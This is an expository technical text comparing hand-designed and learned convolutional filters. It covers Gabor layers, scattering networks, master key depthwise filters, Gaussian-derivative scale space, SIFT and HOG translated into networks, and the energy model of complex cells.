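A trained filter can look like a Gabor function even if the network would work just as well with some other shape. To find out how much the shape matters, researchers put designed filters into a network and measure its accuracy. In a direct swap, they replace the filters of a trained network and leave every other weight unchanged, so the designed filters must serve the same function as the originals. In frozen training, they fix the designed filters first and then train the remaining weights, which is an easier test to pass because those weights can adapt to the filters.

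### Gabor filters in the first layer

*GaborNet* constrains the first layer of AlexNet to Gabor functions. The filters start as a bank of five frequencies and eight orientations, and training adjusts the frequency, orientation, phase and width of each filter instead of its individual weights. After 90 passes through ImageNet, the Gabor version classified 56.0% of test images correctly, compared with 56.7% for an ordinary AlexNet.

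On a smaller task, telling dogs from cats in 25,000 photographs, the Gabor version of a small network reached 79.2% accuracy and the ordinary version 72.6%. The ordinary network reached only 73.2% on its own training images, so it was learning more slowly, not overfitting. On ImageNet, the Gabor version also led by about 2 points after 25 passes through the training data, but the lead later disappeared.

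Pérez and colleagues substituted Gabor layers for the first layer of AlexNet and two other networks, and for the first three layers of VGG16. The effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.08 points to a loss of 3.05, with the largest loss in VGG16. They were mainly interested in adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that an attacker computes to make the network fail. When the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.6% with ordinary layers and 30.1% with Gabor layers. The paper links this difference to the Lipschitz constant, which tended to be smaller for Gabor layers. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input.

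The attack was weaker than it could have been. When the limit doubled from 8 to 16, the accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet on CIFAR-100 rose from 4.8% to 5.4%, even though the higher limit permits every change that the lower one does. The figures therefore overstate robustness, perhaps by different amounts for the two kinds of layer. The advantage of Gabor layers also shrank when the networks trained on attacked images. VGG16 reached 42.0% with ordinary layers and 44.0% with Gabor layers plus a penalty that lowers their Lipschitz constant.

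*Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* applies fixed Gabor filters to the image before passing it to a network that keeps its own first layer. The networks learned to recognise ten objects from one camera distance and were tested on images from three other distances. The best filter bank, which combined two wavelengths and two phases, raised average accuracy from 61.9% to 68.6% for AlexNet, from 92.1% to 94.4% for ResNet-18 and from 87.4% to 88.9% for MobileNetV2. Every bank improved AlexNet's average, but a bank with one wavelength and one phase lowered ResNet-18's to 88.2%.

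Filters that start as Gabor functions sometimes lose that shape when training can change it freely. *Are Gabor Kernels Optimal for Iris Recognition?* (2020) retrained the kernels of an iris-recognition tool, starting once from approximate Gabor functions and once from random weights. Both starts led to similar results. The smallest kernels became edge detectors, the medium ones became blob detectors, and only the largest kept some Gabor properties.

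### Scattering networks

Joan Bruna and Stéphane Mallat developed scattering networks, which have several layers of filters fixed in advance. The filters are wavelets, copies of one small wave at different sizes and orientations. Each wavelet has two parts that differ in phase by a quarter of a cycle, like the two 5×5 Gabor kernels of the previous section. The network computes the modulus, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared responses.

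The modulus makes the output less sensitive to small shifts. In the earlier example, the bar-detecting kernel gave 272 on a bright line under its centre, and the edge-detecting kernel gave 0. If the line moves one pixel to the right, the first response drops to 9 and the second rises to 205. The modulus falls only from 272 to 205, so the line remains easy to detect.

The network then averages the modulus over a region with a smoothing filter φ. Averaging loses the spatial arrangement of strong and weak responses, so a second layer applies wavelets to the modulus map first and averages afterwards. For an image *f* and wavelets ψ₁ and ψ₂, with ∗ for convolution, the two layers compute

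first layer: |*f* ∗ ψ₁| ∗ φ

second layer: ||*f* ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂| ∗ φ

None of these filters is learned from training data. Edouard Oyallon, Eugene Belilovsky and Sergey Zagoruyko tested them on ImageNet in *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017). They used a scattering network in place of the early layers, followed by a trained residual network, and reached a top-5 error of 11.4%. This is about the same as ResNet-18, which learns all its layers. Good classification evidently does not require learned filters in the early layers. As in the Gabor experiments, though, the trained layers could adapt to the fixed ones.

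### Depthwise convolution

Deeper in a network, designed filters are harder to insert, because an ordinary convolution filters over space and mixes channels in a single step. A layer with *C* input and *C* output channels has a separate *k* × *k* kernel for every pair of channels. Output channel *i* is

*Y*ᵢ = Σⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ ∗ *X*ⱼ

A depthwise separable convolution splits this into two steps. The depthwise step gives each input channel one kernel of its own. The pointwise step, a 1×1 convolution, then forms weighted sums of the channels at each position:

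*Y*ᵢ = Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ (*K*ⱼ ∗ *X*ⱼ)

With 96 channels and 7×7 kernels, the ordinary layer has 49 × 96² = 451,584 weights, while the separable one has 49 × 96 + 96² = 13,920. Engineers adopted the separable design because it has fewer weights, but it is also convenient for comparisons with classical filters, because the kernels *K*ⱼ do all the spatial filtering and a researcher can replace them without changing the channel mixing in *W*.

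Most of the experiments below use ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. Each of its 18 blocks has one depthwise layer of 7×7 kernels. The 6,624 kernels in these layers contain about 325,000 of the network's 28 million weights, or just over 1%. The network also has a few ordinary convolutions, one that divides the image into patches at the start and others that shrink the feature maps between stages.

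### Clusters of trained kernels

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected trained depthwise kernels from many networks, with more than a million each of size 5×5 and 7×7. They subtracted the mean from each kernel, scaled it to length 1, and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to reduce each kernel to a single number between 0 and 1. Decoding evenly spaced numbers produces a spectrum of kernel shapes, and the researchers labelled its main parts by eye.

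The most common filter shapes in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny were spots with a bright or dark centre. These resemble a difference of Gaussians (a narrow Gaussian minus a wider one), which classical systems use to detect blobs. Crosses were the next most common, followed by first derivatives, which have a positive and a negative side. Second derivatives were rare.

A 7×7 kernel counted as classified if its cosine similarity with some shape in the spectrum was at least 0.7. By this standard, the method classified 97% of the kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, 81% in HorNet Tiny and 57% in ConvMixer. The threshold is fairly generous, since a kernel with a similarity of 0.7 shares only about half its variance (0.7² = 0.49) with the matching shape. However, two random 7×7 kernels typically have a similarity of only about 0.14 in magnitude, so chance cannot explain these percentages.

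The crosses are the main exception to the classical pattern. They make up almost all of the common shapes in the last depthwise layer of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. Babaiee and colleagues give no exact formula for them, but approximate them by adding a horizontal and a vertical Gaussian ridge. The learned crosses have a stronger centre than this approximation. Crosses are much rarer in EfficientNet-B4, where one layer instead learned many solid squares in a corner of the kernel. The set of shapes therefore depends partly on the architecture.

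*Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022) noted that depthwise kernels resemble classical blurring and edge-detection kernels. It found Gaussian-like kernels particularly in layers that shrink the feature map. This makes sense because keeping only every second value without blurring first can turn fine detail into false coarse patterns. The paper proposed eight fixed kernels, six for detecting edges and two for blurring.

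In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues later argued that deep depthwise filters remain general instead of becoming class-specific. Their full hypothesis is that these filters converge to a common set regardless of dataset, task or architecture.

### Gaussian derivatives and scale space

Scale-space theory, a branch of classical computer vision, explains why Gaussians and their derivatives might be good general-purpose filters. It represents an image *f* as a family of increasingly blurred copies, *L* = *g* ∗ *f*, where

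*g*(*x*, *y*) = (1 / 2πσ²) · exp(−(*x*² + *y*²) / 2σ²)

and σ sets the amount of blur. The theory starts from requirements for the blurring operation. For example, it should treat all directions alike and should not create new structures as the blur increases. Mathematicians and vision researchers derived from such requirements that the operation must be convolution with a Gaussian.

With *s* = σ², the blurred copies obey the diffusion equation, which also describes how heat spreads:

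∂*L*/∂*s* = ½ (∂²*L*/∂*x*² + ∂²*L*/∂*y*²)

As a check, take the image *f* = *x*². Blurring turns it into *x*² + *s*, so the left side of the equation is 1 and the right side is ½ · 2 = 1.

A Gaussian derivative filter measures how the blurred image changes in some direction. The horizontal one is

∂*g*/∂*x* = −(*x*/σ²) · *g*(*x*, *y*)

The first derivative of a Gaussian has one positive and one negative lobe, like a Gabor filter whose envelope is only wide enough for one cycle. The second derivative has a central lobe between two of opposite sign and detects bars. On a pixel grid, differences between neighbouring pixels replace derivatives. The 3×3 filter in the first section, which subtracts the left neighbours from the right ones, is a rough version of the horizontal first-derivative filter.

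### Steering a derivative

The trained derivative kernels lie almost exactly along the horizontal and vertical axes, while photographs contain edges at every angle. Two axes are nevertheless enough for first derivatives. Start at a point (*x*, *y*) of the blurred image *L* and move a distance *t* in the direction φ. The value there is

*L*(*x* + *t* cos φ, *y* + *t* sin φ)

By the chain rule, its rate of change at *t* = 0 is cos φ times the horizontal derivative plus sin φ times the vertical one. This holds for every smooth image, so

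∂_φ = cos φ · ∂ₓ + sin φ · ∂ᵧ

Suppose the horizontal filter gives 30 at some point and the vertical filter gives 40. In the direction with cos φ = 0.6 and sin φ = 0.8, the derivative is 0.6 × 30 + 0.8 × 40 = 50, the largest in any direction at this point. In the perpendicular direction, the derivative is −0.8 × 30 + 0.6 × 40 = 0, as expected along an edge.

The same identity applies to the filters themselves. Since *g* is round, cos φ · ∂ₓ*g* + sin φ · ∂ᵧ*g* is exactly the horizontal filter turned by φ. Filters that one can rotate by adding up a fixed set of filters are called steerable. Second derivatives are steerable too, but they need three filters:

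∂_φφ = cos²φ · ∂ₓₓ + 2 cos φ sin φ · ∂ₓᵧ + sin²φ · ∂ᵧᵧ

A depthwise network can use this identity only approximately. Its pointwise step adds filtered channels, so it would have to combine the horizontal derivative of one channel with the vertical derivative of another, but the identity requires both channels to carry the same map. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) therefore applies the identity only to the population of filters as a whole.

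Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, build the identity into their networks by making every kernel a weighted sum of Gaussian derivatives and training only the weights. Changing σ then resizes all the kernels without changing the weights, so the network can apply what it has learned at one size to other sizes. After training on images at a single scale, the networks still worked well on test images whose sizes varied by a factor of 4. The camera distances above posed the same problem, but here the mathematics of the network ensures the result, apart from the effects of pixels and image borders.

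### Eight filters in place of 6,624

In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of shapes that can replace the trained kernels. They took 50 evenly spaced shapes from an autoencoder's spectrum. For every kernel in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, they found the best approximation of the form *a* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is one of the shapes and *a* and *b* are fitted by least squares. Directly replacing the kernels with these approximations lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.0% to 75.4%.

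They then removed shapes one at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss hurt accuracy least. Accuracy held up until about eight remained, then fell sharply. After a second search among close variants of the ten best shapes, they settled on eight that gave 76.7% accuracy, more than the original 50 shapes. The same eight filters also worked in HorNet Tiny, which they had not used in the search, though its accuracy fell from 82.3% to 76.0%.

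Lindeberg and colleagues matched each of these "master key filters" to a formula from scale-space theory:

- Four filters subtract a pixel from its neighbour, or the neighbour from the pixel, after slight blurring. There is one for each side of the pixel.
- Two take the difference between the neighbours on opposite sides, horizontally or vertically, after blurring with σ of about 1 pixel.
- One sharpens the image by subtracting about half the Laplacian, the sum of the two second derivatives, of a Gaussian.
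- One is a small Gaussian with σ of about 0.6 pixels.

The match is approximate. Scale-space theory predicts an offset of half a pixel for the first four filters, but most of their measured offsets were around 0.6 or 0.7 pixels. One filter that should measure only horizontal change also responded to vertical change, almost 30% as strongly.

Six methods of fitting σ gave slightly different idealised filters. When the researchers swapped these into the trained network without retraining, accuracy was between 61.0% and 65.7%. The best method matched the spatial spread of each idealised filter to that of the learned one. Reducing 6,624 kernels to eight learned shapes lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and replacing those shapes with formulas lowered it by another 11. The formulas capture a large part of what the kernels do, since guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy, but the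 details they omit still affect accuracy when the network's other weights are fixed.

Babaiee and colleagues also tried eight random filters in a direct swap, and accuracy fell to 0.10%, the level of guessing. This is a weak control because a random pattern approximates any smooth kernel poorly, so the least-squares fit gives it a small weight *a* and effectively removes the kernel's spatial structure. A stronger control uses ten evenly spaced shapes from the autoencoder's spectrum. These shapes came from trained kernels, yet they reached only 1.0% in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. They reached 66.3% in HorNet Tiny, so how much the exact selection matters varies between networks.

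### Training around the frozen filters

Frozen training removes nearly all of the accuracy loss. Lindeberg and colleagues fixed every depthwise kernel in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny to one of the eight idealised shapes and trained the rest of the network for 300 passes through ImageNet. Accuracy averaged 82.55% over three runs, compared with 82.79% for the original design. Letting each filter adjust its own σ raised accuracy only to 82.61%.

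| Depthwise kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | Direct swap | Frozen training |
|---|---|---|
| Original, all learned | 83.0% (no swap) | 82.79% (not frozen) |
| Eight learned shapes | 76.7% | 82.70% |
| Eight idealised shapes | 65.7% | 82.55% |
| Eight random shapes | 0.10% | no result |

None of the eight idealised shapes is a cross, even though crosses dominate the original network's last depthwise layer. Training can evidently compensate for their absence, so the designed filters here can replace the learned ones without matching their shapes.

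Of the 6,624 filters chosen for the network's depthwise kernels, 4,176 (63%) are small Gaussians, which, up to a scale factor and a constant, blur their input slightly. Another 915 are sharpening filters, and the remaining 1,533 are first derivatives, the only edge detectors in the set. A classical first stage built to measure gradients has a different balance of filters.

The frozen network also depended on training. Its channel-mixing weights, which make up most of the total, were still learned. So was the ordinary convolution that divides the image into patches, where networks of this kind learn Gabor-like filters. For each of the 6,624 positions, Lindeberg and colleagues chose whichever of the eight shapes was closest to the corresponding kernel in a fully trained network. A designer without a trained network would have needed another way to make these choices.

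The remaining weights came from pretraining in which the network filled in hidden parts of images using ordinary learned kernels, so the channel mixing had already adapted to learned filters before the designed ones replaced them. The eight filters probably don't need this pretraining, because HorNet Tiny had no such pretraining in these experiments and still reached 81.8% with the eight learned shapes frozen, compared with 82.3% normally.

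The frozen filters outperform learned ones when there are few training images. Babaiee and colleagues trained ConvNeXt Femto, a small network of the same family, on 2,040 photographs of flowers. It reached 66.0% with learned kernels, 73.2% with kernels copied from an ImageNet network and 77.7% with the eight frozen shapes. On 3,680 photographs of cats and dogs, the figures were 36.3%, 56.0% and 66.4%. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images, the frozen shapes did slightly worse than learned kernels, at 96.3% against 96.9%. Learned kernels probably did worse on the smaller datasets because a few thousand images are too few to turn random starting kernels into smooth filters. The *GaborNet* results are similar, with a clear gain on dogs and cats and a small loss on ImageNet.

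### Frozen random filters

The available evidence suggests that freezing random filters often does not do much more damage than freezing the eight shapes, which would count against the shapes being special. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, cite a 2022 study by George Cazenavette, Joel Julin and Simon Lucey, who left the spatial filters at their random starting values and trained only the channel mixing. These networks performed similarly to fully trained ones.

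A little algebra shows how this is possible. Suppose that several channels carry the same map *X* and that each has its own kernel *K*ⱼ. The pointwise step then computes

Σⱼ *w*ⱼ (*K*ⱼ ∗ *X*) = (Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *K*ⱼ) ∗ *X*

The network therefore behaves as if it had a single kernel, the weighted sum of the *K*ⱼ. A 7×7 kernel has 49 weights, and 49 random kernels are almost certain to be linearly independent, so the right choice of the *w*ⱼ can produce any 7×7 kernel, including a Gaussian derivative. The two diagonal filters in the first section are a small example of this. In a real network the channels carry different maps, but the maps overlap enough that training may find useful approximations.

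High accuracy after frozen training therefore shows that the designed filters are sufficient, but not that they are necessary, because the network may be able to combine many other sets of filters to the same effect. The direct swap is better evidence about the trained kernels, since the pointwise weights cannot adjust to compensate for a bad match. Repeating the frozen training of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with eight random shapes would fill the empty cell in the table and show how much of the 82.55% depends on the choice of filters. The results on flowers and pets suggest that the choice matters more when data are scarce, but those experiments did not include frozen random filters either.

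### Spatial patterns in ordinary convolutions

Babaiee and colleagues saw no structure in random samples of ordinary convolution kernels from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, but Guth and Ménard found structure by analyzing many kernels together. They trained a version of VGG-11 with 7×7 kernels on ImageNet and, for each layer, computed the covariance between every pair of kernel positions across all the kernels. As in PCA, the leading eigenvectors of this covariance matrix are the patterns that account for most of the variation.

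The leading eigenvectors were nearly the same in every layer except the first, which one would expect to differ because its filters are Gabor-like. Similar eigenvectors appeared with 3×3 and 5×5 kernels and in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They appeared, slightly distorted, even when the researchers gave the ImageNet photographs random labels, so these spatial patterns do not depend on learning what the objects are.

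Guth and Ménard then built a network with only the first five eigenvectors and their negatives as frozen filters. Each input channel passes through all ten filters, then a ReLU and a trained pointwise step. If a filter's response is *r*, the filter and its negative give max(0, *r*) and max(0, −*r*) after the ReLU. Their difference is *r*, and their sum is |*r*|, which is similar to the modulus in a scattering network.

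This network recovered most of the original performance. The pointwise step can compute *r* for each of the five patterns, so it can form any weighted sum of them. The algebra above applies exactly because all the filters act on the same channel. But five patterns cannot produce every kernel, since even a 3×3 kernel has nine independent weights. Most of the performance therefore does not depend on arbitrary spatial kernels.

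With the spatial filters fixed, the researchers could compare how different networks learned to mix channels. Because a channel in one network has no fixed counterpart in another, they first aligned the channels of each pair. Two networks trained on ImageNet from different random starts had very similar channel weights. When one network learned the true labels and the other learned random ones, the similarity fell to about 0.2, on a scale where 1 is the highest similarity that sampling noise allows. The labels strongly affected how the network combined spatial patterns, though they had little effect on the patterns themselves.

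## SIFT and HOG written as convolutional networks

The experiments in the previous section put designed filters into trained networks. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) instead wrote two whole classical descriptors, SIFT and HOG, as networks, taking every weight from the descriptors' formulas. HOG, or histograms of oriented gradients, is a relative of SIFT that covers a whole image with histograms of edge directions. Each step of the two descriptors corresponds to a network operation that performs it, so the descriptors and networks can be compared step by step.

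### Finding SIFT keypoints

SIFT has a detector, which picks out points in an image, and a descriptor, which summarises the patch around each point. Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, designed both for matching, which means finding the same physical point in two photographs even if the camera has moved closer or turned.

The detector blurs the image *I* with Gaussians *G* of increasing width and subtracts each blurred copy from the next:

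*D* = *G*(*k*σ) ∗ *I* − *G*(σ) ∗ *I*

This difference of Gaussians responds to blobs of about its own size. It also approximates the Laplacian ∇²*G*, the sum of the two second derivatives. With σ as the variable in place of σ², the diffusion equation of the previous section reads ∂*G*/∂σ = σ∇²*G*. The step from σ to *k*σ has length (*k* − 1)σ, so

*G*(*k*σ) − *G*(σ) ≈ (*k* − 1)σ · σ∇²*G* = (*k* − 1) · σ²∇²*G*

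Second derivatives shrink as the blur increases. The factor σ² compensates for this, so a large blob and a small one of equal contrast produce equal responses.

A pixel becomes a candidate if its value of *D* is higher than the values of all 26 neighbours or lower than all of them. Eight of the neighbours lie in the same image, and nine lie in each of the two images with slightly more and slightly less blur. Lowe then removes candidates with a magnitude of *D* below 0.03 (for pixel values between 0 and 1), since noise can easily displace them.

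Candidates on a straight edge are also unreliable because they can slide along it. At such a point *D* curves sharply across the edge and hardly at all along it. If the two curvatures are α and β, with α = *r*β, then

(α + β)² / αβ = (*r* + 1)² / *r*

The detector can compute the left side from second derivatives without finding α and β separately. Lowe rejects a point when the result exceeds 12.1, the value for *r* = 10. For example, a point with curvatures of 3 and 1 passes with a result of 5.3, but one with curvatures of 20 and 1 fails with 22. In one 233×189-pixel photograph, the detector found 832 candidates. The contrast test reduced these to 729, and the edge test then reduced them to 536.

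The detector then assigns each surviving keypoint an orientation. It collects the gradient directions around the point in a 36-bin histogram and uses the highest peak as the orientation. If another peak is at least 80% as high, the detector creates a second keypoint at the same place with that peak's orientation, which happens at about 15% of points. The descriptor measures all positions and directions relative to the keypoint's orientation, so rotating the photograph barely changes the descriptor.

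AlexNet has no counterpart to these steps. A convolutional layer applies the same upright filters at every position on its grid, without selecting points or rotating patches. Max pooling partly resembles the search for extrema because both find the largest value in a neighbourhood, but max pooling outputs only the value, while the detector keeps its location.

Dense SIFT (DSIFT) omits the detector and the rotation, and computes upright descriptors on a regular grid, as the recogniser of about 2010 did. DSIFT is the version of SIFT that Mahendran and Vedaldi translated into a convolutional network.

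### From gradients to 128 numbers

The SIFT descriptor first computes the gradient at each pixel by subtracting the left neighbour from the right one and the upper neighbour from the lower one. These two differences form a vector **g**, which points in the direction of the steepest increase in brightness. Its length ‖**g**‖ measures the strength of the edge. Adding a constant to every pixel changes neither difference, so the descriptor does not depend on overall brightness.

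The next step is orientation binning. In SIFT, each gradient adds its length to a histogram with eight bins, centred on directions 45 degrees apart. If a gradient points between two bin centres, SIFT splits its length between those bins in proportion to how close its direction is to each centre. Without this split, a tiny rotation could move the whole length from one bin to the next and change the descriptor abruptly.

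The descriptor then pools the gradients over space. It divides a window of 16×16 samples into 4×4 cells and computes one histogram for each cell. A gradient can therefore shift by up to four samples and still contribute to the same histogram, so the descriptor tolerates small distortions. Here too a gradient near a boundary contributes to the cells on both sides. Across the width of a cell and its surroundings, the weights are

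```
0.125  0.375  0.625  0.875  0.875  0.625  0.375  0.125
```

and at every pixel the weights from neighbouring cells sum to 1. Lowe also gives gradients near the rim of the window less weight, because an error in the position or size of the window affects them most.

Joining the histograms gives a vector of 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. Dividing this vector by its length makes it insensitive to contrast, since doubling every pixel value doubles every gradient and the factor cancels.

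Other changes in lighting don't cancel. Bright areas can saturate the camera's sensor, and a moving lamp brightens some surfaces of an object more than others. Such changes alter the strength of edges more than their direction. Lowe therefore caps each entry of the vector at 0.2 and rescales the result to length 1. He chose 0.2 by experimenting with images of the same objects under different lighting.

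For example, suppose 24 entries of the vector equal 1, one equals 5 and the rest are 0. The vector's length is √(24 + 25) = 7, so the first normalisation gives 24 entries of 0.143 and one of 0.714. Clamping lowers the large entry to 0.2, and the second normalisation gives 0.196 and 0.275. The strong edge now counts 1.4 times as much as each of the others instead of five times.

### How HOG differs

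Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced HOG in 2005 to detect pedestrians. It uses the same gradients and kind of pooling as SIFT, but its cells, typically 8 pixels wide, cover the whole image. In the original version, each cell has nine orientation bins spread over 180 degrees instead of 360. Opposite directions share a bin, so the histogram of these "unsigned" gradients records the angle of an edge but not which side is dark.

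HOG normalises each cell by its surroundings, using overlapping blocks of 2×2 cells. Each cell away from the image border belongs to four blocks. Vedaldi explains in *Histogram of Oriented Gradients (HOG) features* that HOG divides the cell's histogram by the gradient strength of each of these blocks and keeps all four results, clamped at 0.2. Nine bins and four normalisations give 36 numbers per cell. For a cell at the border of a shadow, some of these numbers are normalised mainly by its bright neighbours and others mainly by its dark ones.

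The four copies are largely redundant. Researchers applied PCA to HOG vectors from many images and found that 11 dimensions held essentially all the information and gave the same detection accuracy as the full 36. They also found that signed gradients helped with some object categories and unsigned gradients with others. Their version therefore has 18 signed and 9 unsigned bins, averages each over the four normalisations, and adds four measures of overall gradient strength, for 31 numbers in total. Deformable part models, which detect an object by its parts, used this version, and Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote it as a convolutional network without the last four numbers.

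### The translation

The translation begins with a bank of *K* directional filters, where *K* is 8 for SIFT and 18 for HOG. Let *G*ₓ be the filter that subtracts the left neighbour from the right one and *G*ᵧ the one that subtracts the upper neighbour from the lower one. The filter for direction *k* is

*G*ₖ = cos(2π*k*/*K*) · *G*ₓ + sin(2π*k*/*K*) · *G*ᵧ

This is the steering identity of the previous section applied to pixel differences. For *K* = 8 and *k* = 1, the direction is 45 degrees and the kernel is

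```
 0      −0.71   0
−0.71    0      0.71
 0       0.71   0
```

Convolving the image with this kernel gives ⟨**g**, **u**ₖ⟩, the projection of the gradient **g** onto the unit vector **u**ₖ in direction *k*. This equals ‖**g**‖ times the cosine of the angle between **g** and **u**ₖ.

The next step is to turn projections into histogram entries. SIFT's exact rule is

*h*ₖ = ‖**g**‖ · max(0, 1 − (*K*/2π) · arccos(⟨**g**, **u**ₖ⟩ / ‖**g**‖))

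The arccosine recovers the angle from the projection, and the entry falls in a straight line from ‖**g**‖, when the gradient points exactly along **u**ₖ, to 0 when it points along a neighbouring bin's direction. Networks have no arccosine layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore let the entry fall with the cosine instead of the angle:

*h*ₖ ≈ max(0, ⟨**g**, **u**ₖ⟩ − *a*‖**g**‖) / (1 − *a*), with *a* = cos(2π/*K*)

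This is a ReLU with the threshold *a*‖**g**‖, followed by multiplication by a constant. It agrees with the exact rule when the gradient points along the centre of a bin.

For example, the gradient **g** = (3, 4) has length 5 and points at 53.1 degrees. With eight bins, *a* = cos 45° = 0.707 and the threshold is 3.54. The projection onto the 45-degree direction is (3 + 4)/√2 = 4.95, so the approximate entry is (4.95 − 3.54)/0.293 = 4.83. The exact rule uses the angular distance of 8.1 degrees and gives 5 × (1 − 8.1/45) = 4.10.

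| Bin | Projection | Exact entry | ReLU approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 4.95 | 4.10 | 4.83 |
| 90° | 4.00 | 0.90 | 1.59 |
| 135° | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

The other four projections are negative, so their entries are 0 under both rules. The exact entries add up to 5, the length of the gradient, while the approximate ones add up to 6.41. This excess is zero when the gradient points to the centre of a bin and reaches 48% when it points halfway between two bins, so the approximation gives some edges more weight than others of the same strength. HOG's rule is cruder than either, since in this version it assigns the entire length to the nearest bin. With 18 bins, all 5 goes to the bin at 60 degrees.

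The remaining steps are easier to translate. Pooling into cells is a convolution with fixed weights, such as the row of eight above applied horizontally and vertically. Grouping cells into blocks is another convolution, which copies the histograms of neighbouring cells into separate channels at one position. Dividing by the length of the block is then a special case of AlexNet's local response normalisation. In the formula from the first section, one replaces the constant 2 with 0, the coefficient 0.0001 with 1 and the exponent 0.75 with 0.5, and extends the sum to all channels of the block:

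*b*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ / √(Σⱼ *a*ⱼ²)

Clamping a value at 0.2 needs only a ReLU between two linear steps, because min(*x*, 0.2) = 0.2 − max(0, 0.2 − *x*). For *x* = 0.714, the ReLU gives 0, so the result is 0.2. For *x* = 0.143, it gives 0.057, so the result is still 0.143.

| Descriptor step | Network operation | Standard component? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients in *K* directions | 3×3 convolution | Yes |
| Orientation binning | ReLU with threshold *a*‖**g**‖ | All but the threshold |
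| Pooling into cells | Convolution with fixed weights | Yes |
| Grouping into blocks | Convolution that copies cells | Yes |
| Normalisation | Local response normalisation | Yes |
| Clamping at 0.2 | ReLU between linear steps | Yes |

Mahendran and Vedaldi also used custom components to build exact network versions of SIFT and HOG, whose output was numerically indistinguishable from a standard library's. To reconstruct images from the descriptors, they needed the descriptors' derivatives, which network software computes automatically. They did not train any of these networks.

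### The threshold that did not translate

An ordinary layer subtracts a fixed bias before the ReLU, while the threshold *a*‖**g**‖ is proportional to the strength of the edge. Suppose the bias is 3.54, the correct value for the gradient (3, 4). Doubling the contrast changes the gradient to (6, 8), and three bins respond instead of two. Halving the original contrast reduces the largest projection to 2.47, so no bin responds. The pattern of responses therefore changes with contrast, and later normalisation cannot correct this because it only rescales the pattern.

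With a bias of zero, the pattern stays the same at every contrast, but the bins become less selective because each responds to directions up to 90 degrees from its centre. For example, the gradient (3, 4) gives 3, 4.95, 4 and 0.71 in four neighbouring bins.

A network can still approximate the moving threshold, 0.707‖**g**‖, with one more standard layer. With eight directions and a bias of zero, the sum of the rectified projections is always between 2.41 and 2.61 times ‖**g**‖, so 0.28 times this sum is within about 5% of the threshold. In the example, the sum is 12.66, and 0.28 × 12.66 = 3.54. A 1×1 convolution can subtract this amount from every channel, and a second ReLU then sets negative values to zero. After division by 0.293, the entries are 4.80 and 1.56, compared with 4.83 and 1.59 for the ReLU approximation.

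The larger difference is in the weights, which restrict SIFT and HOG to a small part of what such an architecture can compute. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe all the filters in their translation as "much sparser and simpler" than those in learned networks. A directional filter has at most four nonzero weights on a grey image, while each first-layer filter in AlexNet has 363 weights, most of them nonzero. Each pooling filter uses a single orientation channel, whereas a second-layer filter in AlexNet combines 48 channels with different spatial weights for each.

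### Edges with either side dark

HOG's use of unsigned gradients is the hand-designed step that most closely matches one a network learned. A pedestrian in a dark coat against snow and one in a pale coat against a hedge have similar outlines, but the gradients along them point in opposite directions. To ignore this difference, Vedaldi's program computes a signed histogram, then adds each bin to the one 180 degrees away.

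In the translated network, the filters for directions 180 degrees apart are negatives of each other. If we ignore the threshold, folding adds their rectified responses. As with Guth and Ménard's paired filters, the sum is |*r*|, where *r* is the response of one filter. This sum measures the strength of the edge, regardless of which side is dark.

InceptionV1's second layer, conv2d1, contains units that fold Gabor filter responses the way HOG folds gradients. They are called complex Gabor units, after the complex cells of the visual cortex. Each responds to an edge of one orientation but is relatively insensitive to its exact position and to which side is dark. The layer is a 1×1 convolution, so each unit has one weight per first-layer channel. A complex Gabor unit has positive weights for several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including pairs with opposite signs. The ReLU after the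 first layer sets negative responses to zero, so adding the two outputs of a pair produces |*r*|, the absolute value of the filter's response.

This match covers both what the feature responds to and how it is built, and the weights were learned in training. However, the evidence comes from selected circuits and does not show how equal the weights of opposite filters are across the whole family. Other researchers trained a network without labels to preserve as much information as possible about image patches, and it developed a similar arrangement. Its second-layer units received equal weights from two first-layer units with sign-inverted receptive fields and behaved like complex cells.

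### The energy model

Taking the absolute value of a filter's response removes the sign of an edge, but the result still depends on the edge's position. When a Gabor filter is applied to a grating (a pattern of parallel stripes) of the same wavelength, its response is *A* cos φ, where *A* is proportional to the contrast and φ depends on how the stripes line up with the filter. The absolute value |*A* cos φ| still falls to zero whenever the grating is a quarter of a wavelength from the position that gives the strongest response.

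Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, solved this problem with a second filter that differs in phase by a quarter of a cycle. Its response to the grating is *A* sin φ. Squaring and adding the two gives

(*A* cos φ)² + (*A* sin φ)² = *A*²

which no longer depends on φ. This is the energy model, and the modulus in a scattering network is the square root of the same quantity. Reversing black and white changes the sign of both responses and leaves the energy as it was.

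Adelson and Bergen were modelling motion perception, so their filters were oriented in space and time. A bar moving to the right traces a slanted strip on a plot of position against time, and a filter with the same slant responds to that motion. As a grating drifts past, the output of a single filter oscillates between positive and negative, while the energy stays constant. Many complex cells have a similarly steady response.

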